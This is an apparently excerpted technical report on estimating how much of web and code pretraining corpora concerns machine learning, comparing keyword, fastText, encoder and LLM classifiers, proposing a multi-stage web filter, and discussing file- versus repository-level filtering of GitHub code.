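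Text that teaches machine learning but is labelled as another subject, such as the biology tutorial, may be the bigger problem. FineMath is a collection of web pages that a classifier chose for their mathematical content, but only 61.9% of the documents in its FineMath 3+ version have mathematics as their first or second subject code. Many of the others are labelled as physics or economics. These labels may still be correct, since a page of worked physics problems is about physics and also teaches mathematics. Machine learning is spread across at least as many subjects, including statistics, linguistics, medicine and finance, so counting only documents labelled 006.3, the code for artificial intelligence, would probably miss a good deal of text that teaches it.

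Two other projects have sorted web text by topic, but neither gives a usable figure for machine learning. *Organize the Web* (Wettig et al., 2025) introduced WebOrganizer, which labels each page by topic and format, and applied it to 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl. None of its two dozen topics is specific to machine learning. Machine learning pages would mostly fall under science and technology or software development, so the share of either topic is at best a very loose upper limit on the share of machine learning.

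*The FineWeb Concept Atlas* (Monson, 2026) labels a collection of 14.9 million educational web documents, about 10 billion tokens, with 16,790 concepts. The labels apply to short chunks of text instead of whole documents, so they could identify the one paragraph about training a model in a long article on hospital management. But each chunk has nearly 15 labels on average, and almost half of these describe its tone. "Matter-of-fact" applies to 84% of chunks. The labels therefore overlap even more than arXiv's categories do. "Christianity" and "Religion" appear together in about 2.2 million chunks, and adding their shares would count those chunks twice.

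Monson does not give a share for machine learning. Counting the chunks that have at least one of a list of machine learning concepts would give an estimate only for FineWeb-Edu, the source of the documents. FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages that a classifier rated as educational, so it probably has a larger share of machine learning than the web at large.

### Why 9.30% is the wrong figure

Tice and colleagues' blocklist flagged 9.30% of their pretraining data and 7.88% of their midtraining data. Both figures are around twenty times the top of the range given above, but the blocklist targeted discussion of AI in general, so it could flag even a film review that mentions HAL 9000.

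For comparison, computer science and software together make up about 7.6% of Essential-Web. This is only a rough check because the two corpora differ, but it would be very strange if technical writing on machine learning made up a larger share of one corpus than nearly all technical writing on computers did of the other. If machine learning content were 0.5% of the data and the blocklist caught all of it, about 95% of what the blocklist flagged would still be other content.

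The blocklist probably missed some technical text as well. For example, the forum answer about leaked test data in scikit-learn could easily contain no phrase about artificial intelligence. So 9.30% isn't a strict upper limit on machine learning content, although the true share is almost certainly far lower.

### Measuring a small share

The most direct way to measure the share is to draw documents at random and have people label them. If they find 20 machine learning documents among 10,000, the estimated share is 0.2%. The uncertainty comes from the standard error:

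standard error = √(share × (1 − share) ÷ number of documents) = √(0.002 × 0.998 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.045%

The true share will usually be within about two standard errors of the estimate, here between 0.11% and 0.29%. That range is narrow enough to tell whether machine learning material is a trivial part of the corpus. A sample of 1,000 would be nearly useless, because if the true share were 0.2%, the sample would have about a 14% chance of containing no machine learning documents.

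Labellers also make mistakes and disagree. Hojel and colleagues had six people label a total of 1,150 documents for subject, format, reasoning depth and education level. Kappa between pairs of people ranged from 0.38 to 0.54, and each person agreed more with the two language models in the comparison than with the other people. A yes-or-no question with a written rule should be easier, but with only 20 machine learning documents in the sample, five doubtful cases would change the estimate by a quarter.

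A classifier can cover the whole corpus, but its raw count can be badly wrong when the category is rare. It flags two groups of documents: the machine learning documents it catches and the harmless ones it mistakes for them. So

flagged share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Rearranging this gives the true share:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

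Epidemiologists use the same correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

If a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 1.2% of a corpus, the true share of machine learning documents is (0.012 − 0.010) ÷ (0.90 − 0.010), or about 0.22%, less than a fifth of the flagged share. Out of 100,000 documents, the classifier would flag 1,200, of which only about 200 would be about machine learning.

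The correction works only if the developer knows the false-positive rate very precisely. Here is what happens to the same example when that rate changes a little:

| False-positive rate | Estimated true share |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.45% |
| 0.9% | 0.34% |
| 1.0% | 0.22% |
| 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1.2% | 0% |

At 1.3% the estimate would be negative, which would mean the developer had measured something wrongly. Recall matters much less. If it were 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only from 0.22% to 0.25%.

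Measuring a false-positive rate of 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point would require labeling about 38,000 harmless documents. They would need to come from the corpus being filtered, because a classifier that rarely errs on news and recipes may err often on statistics lecture notes.

Combining the two methods is usually better. The developer runs the classifier, then has people label a random sample of the documents it flagged and another of those it did not. In the example, they might label 1,000 flagged documents and find that 169 are about machine learning. Since the classifier flagged 1.2% of the corpus, these represent 1.2% × 16.9%, or 0.20% of it. They might then label 10,000 unflagged documents and find two that the classifier missed, which represent another 0.02%. The total is 0.22%, as before, but the developer did not need to know the false-positive rate in advance. Most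 of the remaining uncertainty comes from the two missed documents, since another sample might easily have contained none or five.

All of these methods count documents, but a developer who wants to know how much text filtering would remove needs to count tokens. Documents in Essential-Web have about 1,000 tokens on average, while an arXiv paper has about 18,000. If one document in every thousand were such a paper and the rest were average web pages, papers would be 0.1% of the documents but 1.8% of the tokens. Weighting each labelled document by its length corrects for this, but a few very long documents can then dominate the result, so the sample has to be larger.

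## Finding machine learning papers and web pages with classifiers

Most web pages have no subject label, so a developer who wants to remove machine learning content needs a classifier to find it. The classifiers that take the least compute use only a document's source, while those that take the most run a large language model on its text. Researchers who track the growth of AI have tested nearly every kind on scientific papers, but there seems to be no comparable test on ordinary web pages.

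### Kinds of classifier, from cheap to expensive

A source or tag rule classifies a document as machine learning or not by its web address or existing labels, which takes almost no computing power. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts a paper as AI if OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, tags it as "AI" or "machine learning". Papers on language, speech or vision count only if they also have one of those two tags. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) adopts this rule and notes that it favours precision over coverage. For web pages, the equivalent is a list of sites, such as the documentation pages of machine learning libraries. This works badly for sites that cover many subjects, including most forums and blogging platforms.

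A keyword filter searches a document's text for terms on a blocklist. Many terms have more than one meaning, so the filter can flag unrelated documents. Tice and colleagues put "transformer" on their blocklist and ignored capitalization, so a page about electrical substations would match. They also flagged any document that combined a word such as "robot" with one from a list of negative terms, which included "goals", so a report on a robot football match would probably match too. They adjusted the blocklist until it caught all 230 of their labelled examples of hostile AI and other hostile non-human minds. Because they designed the list around those examples, this result is weak evidence of its recall on new documents. They think the method is probably unsuitable for production training runs.

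Keyword lists also go out of date. In *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* (2021), Dunham, Melot and Murdick tested a list of 100 terms that their group, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had compiled in early 2019. The list worked best on papers from 2019 and steadily worse on older ones. It would presumably do badly on newer papers too, since it contains "fuzzy clustering" and "Boltzmann machine" but not "transformer" or "language model".

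A bag-of-words model learns from examples which words matter. The best known is fastText, which represents each word as a list of numbers, averages these over the document, and turns the average into a score. It is fast enough to run on a whole web crawl. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a dataset for training language models, chose fastText partly for its efficiency and trained a classifier on 400,000 documents, half of them good examples and half bad. But averaging discards most of the information in word order, and one paragraph about neural networks in a long page barely changes the average.

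*ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* reports that a fastText classifier found only 25.2% of pages on the code websites where the subject codes found about 97%. The classifier matched the codes' recall only at a threshold so low that it kept nearly half the crawl. The comparison is a little unfair to fastText, because its training examples were high-quality documents, so it may have learned to recognise quality as well as subject.

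A small encoder is a language model that represents text as numbers rather than generating more text. Examples include SciBERT, which was trained on scientific papers, and ModernBERT, a newer, general-purpose model. A developer fine-tunes the encoder on labelled documents so that it can estimate the probability that a new document belongs to the category. The encoder uses context, so it can distinguish an electrical transformer from the type of neural network with the same name. It tends to fail on text unlike its training examples. SciBERT can process only 512 tokens at once and ModernBERT about 8,000, so the developer has to split longer documents or ignore the text beyond the limit.

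A prompted large model needs no training examples. The developer describes the rule in ordinary language, adds the document, and receives a label and, if requested, a reason. The main problem is speed. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reported that GPT-5 took 5.5 seconds per text to sort parliamentary speeches by topic. At that rate, one copy of the model would need about 4,000 years to label the 23.6 billion documents in Essential-Web.

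Large models can also give confidence scores that are hard to use. In *AI on AI*, Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to label whether each paper was relevant to AI and to give the probability that it was. Most of the probabilities were either 0.95 or 0.2, which leaves a developer little room to adjust the threshold. GPT-4 typically gave 0.95 to papers that it had correctly labelled as not about AI.

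### Using a large model to train a small one

Developers often have a large model label only a sample and then train a small model on those labels, as Essential AI did, because this costs less than running the large model on everything. For *Organize the Web*, researchers had a language model with 8 billion parameters label a million web pages, and one with 405 billion parameters label 100,000 of them again. They trained their small classifiers first on the 8-billion-parameter model's labels and then on 80,000 of the 405-billion-parameter model's labels, keeping the other 20,000 pages for checking.

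The small model also learns the large model's mistakes. If the large model labels every page about statistics as machine learning, the small one will probably do the same, and the two will agree almost perfectly. The small model therefore still has to be checked against human labels, even when its agreement with the large model is high. Some pages are ambiguous. In *Organize the Web*, the largest model was at least 75% confident of its topic choice for only 86% of pages.

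Running even a small encoder on billions of pages takes a lot of compute, so developers usually run faster tests first. Suppose keywords and fastText reduce Essential-Web to the 3% of pages most likely to be about machine learning, which is roughly 700 million pages. Essential AI's half-billion-parameter model took a week to label the whole collection, so at the same speed it would label this 3% in about five hours.

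Later stages can't recover pages that an earlier stage discards. If the first-stage tests pass 95% of the machine learning pages and the encoder then catches 95% of those, the filter finds only about 90% overall. The first threshold should therefore be low, since the encoder can remove the extra false positives.

### How well classifiers find AI papers

The early studies are now mostly of historical interest, because the models and the vocabulary of the field have changed. They still show how much a result depends on the test set.

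Dunham and colleagues used arXiv's subject categories instead of defining AI themselves. They trained SciBERT to predict from a paper's title and abstract whether the paper was in any of six categories: AI, language, vision, machine learning, robotics or multiagent systems. They used 80% of about 1.06 million papers from 2010 to 2019 for training and 10% for the final test. The classifier had 83% precision and 85% recall, compared with 76% and 43% for the keyword list.

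A separate classifier for the machine learning category found only 47% of its papers. A likely reason is that more than 40% of those papers had another primary category, and authors differ in how readily they add machine learning as a second one. Two similar vision papers may therefore have different labels for reasons that don't appear in their abstracts. This makes arXiv categories better training labels for AI as a whole than for machine learning.

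In *Identifying AI Research*, Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023) replaced SciBERT with SPECTER, an encoder trained partly on citations between papers. Their SPECTER classifier, trained on more recent papers, reached 89% precision and 87% recall. An updated keyword list reached 79% precision and 62% recall. "Fields of study", which are subject tags that a program assigns by comparing papers with Wikipedia articles, reached 80% precision and 64% recall. Grouping papers by their citations gave 89% precision and 72% recall.

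They also tried all four methods on papers from 13 leading AI conferences, where a good method should flag nearly everything. The arXiv classifier flagged 81%, citation groups 76%, keywords 50% and fields of study 44%. Some of the misses were reasonable, such as a study of the Silk Road online market from a conference about the web. But the arXiv classifier also missed a paper on distributed optimisation, a miss that would matter to a developer because the topic is relevant to splitting a training run across many machines.

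*An ensemble approach for research article classification* (Lu et al., 2024) combines three methods. A decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions, classifies each article by its subject categories. SciBERT scores the title and abstract, and a set of text patterns looks for terms such as "deep learning". A support vector machine, a method that finds a boundary between two groups, then turns the three results into one decision. The combination reached 91.5% precision and 97.3% recall on 4,000 articles that two computer science students had labelled, with an expert settling disputes. SciBERT alone had slightly higher precision, at 92.8%, but only 89.6% recall.

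The 97% applies only to articles that a broad search had already found. That search returned about 2.5 million articles, and the combined classifier flagged roughly 40% of them. Lu et al. also ran the classifier on 2,500 random articles from the whole database, the Web of Science. It flagged 110, and the search would have found 105 of those. This suggests the search missed about 5% of AI articles, but the check could not detect articles that the classifier also missed.

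Toney-Wails and colleagues tested whether GPT models could replace expert labellers. GPT-4's labels agreed with arXiv's categories for 94% of 2,500 papers. However, only about 16% of the papers in their arXiv collection were about AI, so if the sample had the same mix, labelling every paper "not AI" would have matched arXiv about 84% of the time. The researchers also suspect that GPT-4 may have memorised some of the papers during training.

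They then had GPT label about 76,000 papers from all fields and trained SPECTER on the results. This version found 82% of a set of papers from the same 13 conferences, while an earlier one trained on arXiv categories found 73%. The new training set included unrelated papers from all of science, which may have helped, since arXiv's papers are nearly all technical. However, the conference test measures only recall, which a classifier can raise by flagging more papers. On a separate set of GPT-labelled papers, the new version had 92% recall but only 70% precision.

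In *DeepDiveAI*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2024) built a two-stage pipeline to find AI papers in a database of 92 million records. The first stage was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, trained on word counts from 44,000 papers. Half came from three machine learning conferences and half from fields such as nursing and agriculture. The LSTM correctly classified 98.6% of similar papers, but only about 70% of 1,963 computer science papers that experts had checked. Roughly two-thirds of the 1,963 papers were about AI, so labeling every paper as AI would have done nearly as well.

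The LSTM kept about 9.5 million records. Zhou and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Plus, a large model from Alibaba, label a tenth of these, then used the labels to train BERT, the general-purpose encoder on which SciBERT is based. BERT reduced the set to 4.4 million. On the computer science papers, it found 99% of those about AI but also wrongly flagged 63% of the rest. This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues' claim that the model produces few false positives. Qwen itself wrongly flagged only 21%, so BERT had learned only a rough approximation of Qwen's labelling. The LSTM found just 82% of the AI papers in this test, so the full pipeline could not have found more than that.

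| Classifier | Test set | Share about AI | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciBERT (Dunham and colleagues) | About 106,000 arXiv papers | 10% | 83% | 85% |
| SPECTER (Schoeberl and colleagues) | 234,353 arXiv papers | 16% | 89% | 87% |
| Combined method (Lu et al.) | 4,000 articles from a broad AI search | About 40% | 92% | 97% |
| SPECTER with GPT labels (Toney-Wails and colleagues) | 11,456 papers from all fields, labelled by GPT | 2% | 70% | 92% |
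| BERT stage (Zhou and colleagues) | 1,963 computer science papers | About 68% | 77% | 99% |

This table is not a fair way to rank the classifiers, because the test sets differ in difficulty and high precision is easier to achieve when more of the papers are about AI.

Newer studies have mostly applied such classifiers rather than trying to improve on these scores. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, used BERT to look for AI in 41.3 million natural science papers and flagged 0.75% of them. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.875 against labels from 12 experts. Most of the flagged papers apply AI to another field, such as biology papers that use a neural network, and the main-subject rule would keep these in the training data. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reused the classifier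 on 848,750 papers and noted that it also flags papers that merely discuss AI, such as one about AI regulation. A developer would therefore need to retrain the classifier with different labels.

Researchers still use keywords as a first step. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) describes a broad keyword search of software engineering papers that flagged 2,009 records. The researchers checked each one and removed 67 false positives and three records that were not papers. This precision is very good, but about 40% of all the papers in the study were about AI, which makes high precision easier to achieve. The researchers checked only the flagged records, so they could not measure recall.

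### Why web pages are harder

None of these studies tested its classifier on ordinary web pages. Titles and abstracts are unusually easy to classify because authors write them to tell readers what the paper is about. A blog post on fine-tuning a language model might have a joke for a title and begin with three paragraphs on an unrelated subject. Hao and colleagues' classifier takes at most 256 tokens of an abstract, and the same limit might cut off such a post before its technical part.

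Forum answers, by contrast, are often too short to classify easily. An answer to someone whose training run keeps crashing may be just an error message and "try a smaller batch size". A person who knows the field would immediately recognise this as machine learning, but it contains none of the terms on CSET's list. The classifier is more likely to identify the answer correctly if the developer keeps it together with the question.

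Lecture slides are written in fragments, and text extraction loses or garbles the diagrams and equations that contain much of their meaning. A deck on training neural networks might come out as a few headings and a string of broken symbols, which is nothing like the training examples of a classifier that learned from abstracts.

Translations can get past a filter that works well in English. CSET recommends its arXiv classifier for English papers and keywords for Chinese ones, although it has not directly tested the Chinese keywords. If a filter removes an English tutorial but leaves a Chinese translation, a large model can probably still learn much of what the tutorial teaches. The developer therefore needs labelled examples in every major language of the corpus.

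Machine learning passages inside other documents are easy to miss if only a summary is searched. Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, searched papers' acknowledgements for mentions of supercomputers and found only 62–70% of the papers that a language model identified from the full text. They searched for hardware, not machine learning, but a summary could easily omit a model that a paper describes only in its methods section.

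Keyword searches make mistakes even when they cover a paper's full text. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) searched the full text of scientific papers for mentions of language models, and tried using related terms such as "fine-tuning" to confirm them. This let in irrelevant mentions from papers that happened to contain those terms and rejected genuine mentions from papers that didn't.

Classifying each passage separately is more promising. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) used a large model to label individual lines of web pages, then trained an encoder on those labels. The encoder identified clean lines with 86–88% precision and 91–92% recall. Its task was to separate useful text from clutter, so the figures don't apply to finding machine learning text, but they do show that an encoder can usefully classify single lines.

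The web also contains many kinds of irrelevant pages that a classifier trained on papers has not seen. Adverts for AI-powered toothbrushes, job listings for data scientists and investment tips about chip makers all use the vocabulary of machine learning without teaching any of it. Machine learning is also rarer on the web than in any of the test sets above, so the same false positive rate would give lower precision.

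### A pipeline for web text

The procedure below is one way to build a filter that takes these problems into account. It uses several stages, as do the biology filters in *Deep Ignorance*. Its numbers are reasonable starting points, but nobody has tested this exact design.

1. Write the labelling rule, with examples of hard cases. Ask labellers to choose between research, teaching material, applied work, foundations, general talk about AI, and unrelated text. This lets the developer move the boundary later without labelling everything again.
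2. Prepare the text. Remove duplicates, menus and adverts, identify the language, and split long pages into passages of about 500 tokens. Keep forum questions with their answers.
3. Set aside an audit set before training anything. Draw 10,000 pages at random, then add several hundred from each difficult group, such as forum answers, slides, translated tutorials, statistics notes and AI news. Record how heavily each group is over-represented, so that the results can be weighted to match the corpus. Two people should label every page independently, without seeing a classifier's score, and a third should settle disagreements.
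4. Have a large model label about 200,000 other passages. Choose some at random, some that contain machine learning terms, and some that look similar but are about something else. DeepDiveAI's LSTM shows what can happen when the unrelated examples are too easy. Ask for a category and a short reason, and allow "unsure" as an answer.
5. Have people label 2,000 of the same passages and compare. If the large model keeps making one kind of mistake, such as treating all statistics as machine learning, correct the prompt and run it again.
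6. Train a fastText classifier and a small encoder on the corrected labels. Use a multilingual encoder if the corpus contains much text in other languages.
7. Run the cheap tests on the whole corpus. Send a page to the encoder if it comes from a known machine learning site, contains a distinctive term such as "backpropagation", or has even one passage with a moderately high fastText score. Set that score on a separate group of labelled pages, low enough to let through at least 95% of the machine learning pages.
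8. Run the encoder on every passage of the remaining pages. Remove a page if machine learning passages make up more than half of its text, which is a rough version of the main-subject rule. Send close calls to the large model. A stricter developer could also cut machine learning passages out of the pages that stay.
9. Run the finished filter on the audit set and report precision and recall for each language and type of page. Then have people label new random samples of the pages that the filter removed, the pages that the encoder cleared, and the pages that never reached the encoder. The last sample should be the largest, because misses there are rare and each one stands for a great many pages.
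10. Add the mistakes from the new samples to the training set and train the classifiers again. Never train on the audit set. Draw new audit pages for each new crawl, because a filter built on last year's vocabulary may miss this year's methods.

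## Finding machine learning code in public repositories

A script that trains a neural network may contain hardly any ordinary sentences, so a classifier built for papers and web pages isn't much use on it. But programmers rarely write a learning algorithm from scratch. They load a library instead, and the program has to name it. Most methods for finding machine learning code start from those names, and they are unreliable when a program names a library that has many other uses, or names none at all.

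### What a code corpus contains

Much of the public code in training data comes from GitHub, a site where programmers keep each project in a folder called a repository. The best-documented collection is The Stack v2, which Lozhkov, Li and colleagues describe in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024). The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) calls it the current industry standard, although its code comes from a September 2023 snapshot.

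Lozhkov and colleagues took the main version of each GitHub repository from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code. They removed duplicates, machine-generated files and code whose licences restrict reuse, then added other text useful to programmers. The resulting dataset has more than 900 billion tokens.

Python, the usual language for machine learning, accounts for 56 million files and about 10% by size of the code in the 32 popular languages that Lozhkov and colleagues list. The largest of the 32 is Markdown, a text format rather than a programming language. People use it for README files (the page that introduces a project), manuals and tutorials.

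The added text includes a lot of teaching material. Lozhkov and colleagues collected the manuals of TensorFlow, Google's neural network library, and of Hugging Face, which makes Transformers, a popular library for language models. They also included 11.4 million Stack Overflow questions, about 30 billion tokens of arXiv papers, and GitHub threads in which people report bugs and work out fixes. A filter that examined only program files would leave all of this in the corpus.

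The collection also has about 4 million notebooks, documents that mix code with notes and results. Another 580,000 come from Kaggle, a site that runs machine learning competitions.

### How much of it is machine learning

GitHub's annual activity report, *Octoverse* (2025), counts 4.3 million AI-related repositories, about 1.1% of the 395 million public repositories. Its definition is loose and covers any repository that has a tag such as "AI", "ML" or "LLM" or that GitHub's own classification picks out. The count therefore includes projects that the main-subject rule would keep in the training data, such as a shopping site with a chatbot.

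The share varies widely by language. The table below compares the number of AI repositories in each language, from GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built*, with all new repositories in the year to August 2025.

| Main language | New repositories | New AI repositories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 9.26 million | 582,000 | 6.3% |
| TypeScript | 5.39 million | 86,000 | 1.6% |
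| JavaScript | 9.35 million | 88,000 | 0.9% |
| C++ | 1.70 million | 7,800 | 0.5% |

If these shares applied to the text in The Stack v2, AI code in Python would make up about 0.6% of the collection, and AI code in the other three languages another 0.2%. The true share of machine learning content could be higher, because many owners never tag their work and the table leaves out repositories made up mainly of notebooks. It could also be lower, because many AI repositories only use a finished model and AI projects were less common in 2023.

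A reasonable guess is that 0.5% to 3% of public code is machine learning content under the main-subject rule. In a collection of 900 billion tokens, that is 4.5 to 27 billion. Machine learning is therefore probably more common in code than on the web, where the estimate was 0.05% to 0.5%.

The share of public code that relates to machine learning is probably rising. According to GitHub, the number of AI-related repositories nearly doubled in under two years, while the number of public repositories grew by about a fifth in one year. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) describes another record year. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026) reports that developers merged 1.3 billion pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in the 12 months to September 2026, up from about 519 million in the year covered by the previous *Octoverse*.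 A developer collecting code today would get a very different mix from the one in The Stack v2.

### Seven weak signals

Repository owners can add topic tags to help people find their work. RepositoryStats' *Statistics for topic machine-learning* lists 8,136 repositories tagged "machine-learning" among the 603,442 it tracks, or 1.3%. This is a poor estimate of how common machine learning code is, because tags are optional and an owner might choose "deep-learning" or "pytorch" instead. The repositories trending under the tag also include some that teach no machine learning, such as a list of internships and a tool that compares résumés with job adverts.

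Dependency files list the libraries that a program needs. GitHub's *The State of the Octoverse* used 2018 data to identify the most common libraries in projects tagged as machine learning or data science. Nearly three-quarters used NumPy, a library for arithmetic on large tables of numbers. Nearly 40% used scikit-learn, and nearly a quarter used TensorFlow.

Each percentage is roughly the recall of a filter that looks only for that library. Precision depends on how often other projects use the library, which the data doesn't cover. Suppose 6,000 of 100,000 Python repositories are about machine learning, and 15% of the rest use NumPy, 2% use scikit-learn and 0.2% use TensorFlow.

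| Library | Machine learning repositories found | Other repositories flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy | 4,500 | 14,100 | 24% | 75% |
| scikit-learn | 2,400 | 1,880 | 56% | 40% |
| TensorFlow | 1,500 | 188 | 89% | 25% |

Searching for NumPy flags too much unrelated code, because physicists, economists and engineers also use it, while searching for TensorFlow misses most machine learning code. A list of several specialised libraries would work better than any one of them, but it needs regular updates. PyTorch, for example, is now the usual choice for research but was not in the top ten in 2018.

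Some projects have no usable dependency file. *Software engineering for deep learning applications* (Panourgia, Plessas and Spinellis, 2023) cites an earlier study in which many open-source machine learning projects managed their dependencies poorly.

Import statements are the lines in a program that load a library, such as "import torch" for PyTorch. They show which files use the library, whereas a dependency file lists the libraries for the whole project. But a script that prepares training data may import only pandas, a general library for tables, and a file that describes an experiment may import only other files in the same project. In the worked example further on, searching for imports finds only 37% of the machine learning text.

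Notebooks are some evidence of machine learning because they are popular for experiments, but people also use them for homework, sales figures and astronomy. GitHub counted 2.42 million repositories with notebooks in 2025, and about 403,000 new AI repositories made up mainly of notebooks. The two counts aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that most repositories with notebooks may have nothing to do with AI. Filtering on notebooks would also have low recall, since only 21% of the repositories that RepositoryStats lists under "machine-learning" consist mainly of notebooks.

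Reading the cells inside a notebook is better, because they contain both import statements and explanations, but it takes some preparation. In *StarCoder* (2023), 97% of the notebooks with a known language were in Python, but more than 30,000 notebooks didn't specify a language. Lozhkov and colleagues had to discard 3 million of their 11 million notebooks because the files didn't convert properly.

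README files are ordinary prose, so the text classifiers from the previous section should work well on them. But only about 63% of public repositories have one, according to GitHub. If machine learning repositories are typical, a filter that relied on READMEs alone could find at most about 63% of them.

File names such as "train.py" and "model.py" can indicate machine learning code, but web programmers also use "models.py" for the file that describes their database. Suppose 6% of Python files are about machine learning, and 4% of those are named "model", compared with 2% of other Python files. A rule that removed every file with that name would have 11% precision and 4% recall.

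Learned code classifiers are encoders that a developer fine-tunes on labelled program files. They can recognise a typical training loop (make a prediction, measure the error, adjust the weights, repeat) even if the file imports no familiar machine learning library. However, if the developer takes the labels from import statements, the classifier may learn only to detect those statements. Deleting the import lines from some of the training examples would force it to use the rest of the file.

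The rarity of machine learning material lowers a classifier's precision here, as it does on the web. If 1% of the files in The Stack v2 were about machine learning, a classifier with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 1% would be wrong about slightly more than half of the files it flagged.

### Where to get labelled examples

Researchers have collected several sets of machine learning repositories, mostly to study how people write such software. These sets are a useful source of examples, but they don't reliably show how well a filter works.

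*The State of the ML-universe* (Gonzalez, Zimmermann and Nagappan, 2020) compared 700 AI and machine learning tools and 4,524 applications with 4,101 unrelated repositories. Separating tools from applications helps because a library for training networks clearly belongs in the target category, while an application may not. A classifier also needs examples of code to keep, which the unrelated repositories provide.

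As with the tests on research papers, precision measured on the set that Gonzalez and colleagues built would be misleadingly high, because more than half of the set is about AI. A classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would have 96% precision on it, but only 15% on a collection where 1% of repositories are about machine learning.

Panourgia and colleagues started with a list of deep learning libraries and used GitHub's dependency records to find projects that rely on them. They removed duplicates, forked copies, projects with too few stars, and projects less than half written in Python. These steps make sense for studying serious projects, but they leave out the small, unpopular repositories that a corpus filter also has to catch. The set also can't fairly test a filter that identifies machine learning code by its dependencies, because every project in it was selected that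 way.

Their list of libraries is also dated. It includes Caffe, Chainer and Lasagne, which few people would choose for a new project today. Panourgia and colleagues found TensorBoard, a tool for plotting the progress of a training run, in about half of the repositories they studied. TensorBoard's log files might help identify projects whose libraries are missing from the list.

CSET's larger set of 291,264 repositories includes any that a scholarly publication refers to or that have one of a hand-picked list of AI tags. The first criterion brings in software from every science, so a developer would have to remove a lot of unrelated code before using the set as examples of machine learning. CSET also found that as the field grew, the average AI repository had fewer forks and code changes, because work spread over many more projects. A list of famous repositories would therefore cover less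 of the field than it once did.

The NICHE dataset, released in 2023, is smaller and more carefully checked. It has 572 popular Python machine learning projects, 441 of which its creators judged to be well engineered. Since all 572 are about machine learning, a developer could use them to estimate a filter's recall on popular projects, but would need repositories on other subjects to measure its precision.

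### Removing files or whole repositories

A developer has to decide whether to filter individual files or whole repositories. For example, a hypothetical repository for a website that identifies plant diseases from photographs might list PyTorch in its dependency file and contain 25,000 tokens in its other files.

| File | Contents | Tokens | Machine learning content? | Imports PyTorch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
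| train.py | Training loop | 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| model.py | Design of the network | 1,500 | Yes | Yes |
| predict.py | Runs the finished model on a photo | 500 | No | Yes |
| config.yaml | Learning rate and other settings | 300 | Yes | No |
| results.ipynb | Notebook comparing training runs | 3,000 | Yes | No |
| augment.cu | GPU code that speeds up training | 1,200 | Yes | No |
| README.md | Mostly instructions for training | 1,500 | Yes | No |
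| Website files | Pages, accounts and payments | 15,000 | No | No |

The machine learning content comes to 9,500 tokens, or 38% of the repository. Here is what three simple rules would do:

| Rule | Tokens removed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each file that imports PyTorch | 4,000 | 88% | 37% |
| Remove the repository if it lists PyTorch | 25,000 | 38% | 100% |
| Remove the repository if most of it is machine learning | 0 | – | 0% |

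The file rule removes the training loop but keeps the settings that made it work and the notebook that records which runs failed. Someone could still learn quite a lot about machine learning from the remaining files. The second rule removes all of this material, but it also removes 15,000 tokens of ordinary web programming. Across a whole corpus, such losses might make the model a worse programmer.

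It seems best to combine repository-level and file-level filtering. If nearly all of a repository is about machine learning, the developer can remove it whole, which also catches its settings, scripts and notes. In a mixed repository, a classifier can judge each file with the README and dependency file as context. Judging files separately matters most for companies that keep all of their software in one repository, where a single folder of machine learning code would otherwise cause all the other code to be removed.

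### Code that is easy to misjudge

The Stack v2 contains more C++ than Python, at 211 gigabytes compared with 192. Most of the C++ has nothing to do with AI, but some of the most important machine learning code is written in C++ or in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs. This code often doesn't import PyTorch or any similar library, and PyTorch itself depends on code of this kind. A CUDA file may contain references only to general GPU tools, so it can be as hard to label as the matrix code described earlier.

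Counting repositories by main language makes C++ and GPU code for machine learning look rarer than it is. GitHub assigns each repository one main language, so GPU code inside a Python project counts as Python. C++ is also more common in popular projects. It is the main language of 3.8% of the repositories that RepositoryStats lists under "machine-learning", but of less than 1% of GitHub's new AI repositories. One well-known C++ project is llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers. To identify C++ and GPU files as machine learning code, a classifier has to rely on clues such as functions named "attention" or "softmax", and on the rest of the repository.

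Configuration files are short and look much alike whatever the program does. A file that sets a learning rate and a number of attention layers is easy to recognise as part of a machine learning program, but one that contains only "batch: 64" and a file path is not. Lozhkov and colleagues removed YAML and JSON configuration files only if they were longer than 512 lines, so most training settings would have stayed in their collection.

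Ordinary software that calls a model causes the opposite mistake. GitHub found that 1.13 million public repositories import an LLM SDK, a set of tools from a company such as OpenAI for sending prompts to its models and receiving answers. A recipe app can do this without containing anything about how to train a model, and the main-subject rule keeps it. If all of these repositories are among the 4.3 million that GitHub counts as AI-related, they make up about a quarter of them. Repositories that import an SDK are still worth checking, because some SDKs can also start a fine-tuning run.

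Programmers sometimes copy a library's code into their own project instead of listing it as a dependency. A game might therefore contain a complete neural network library in a folder called "third_party", with no mention of it in the dependency file. If the filter classifies the game's repository by its main subject, the library stays in the corpus.

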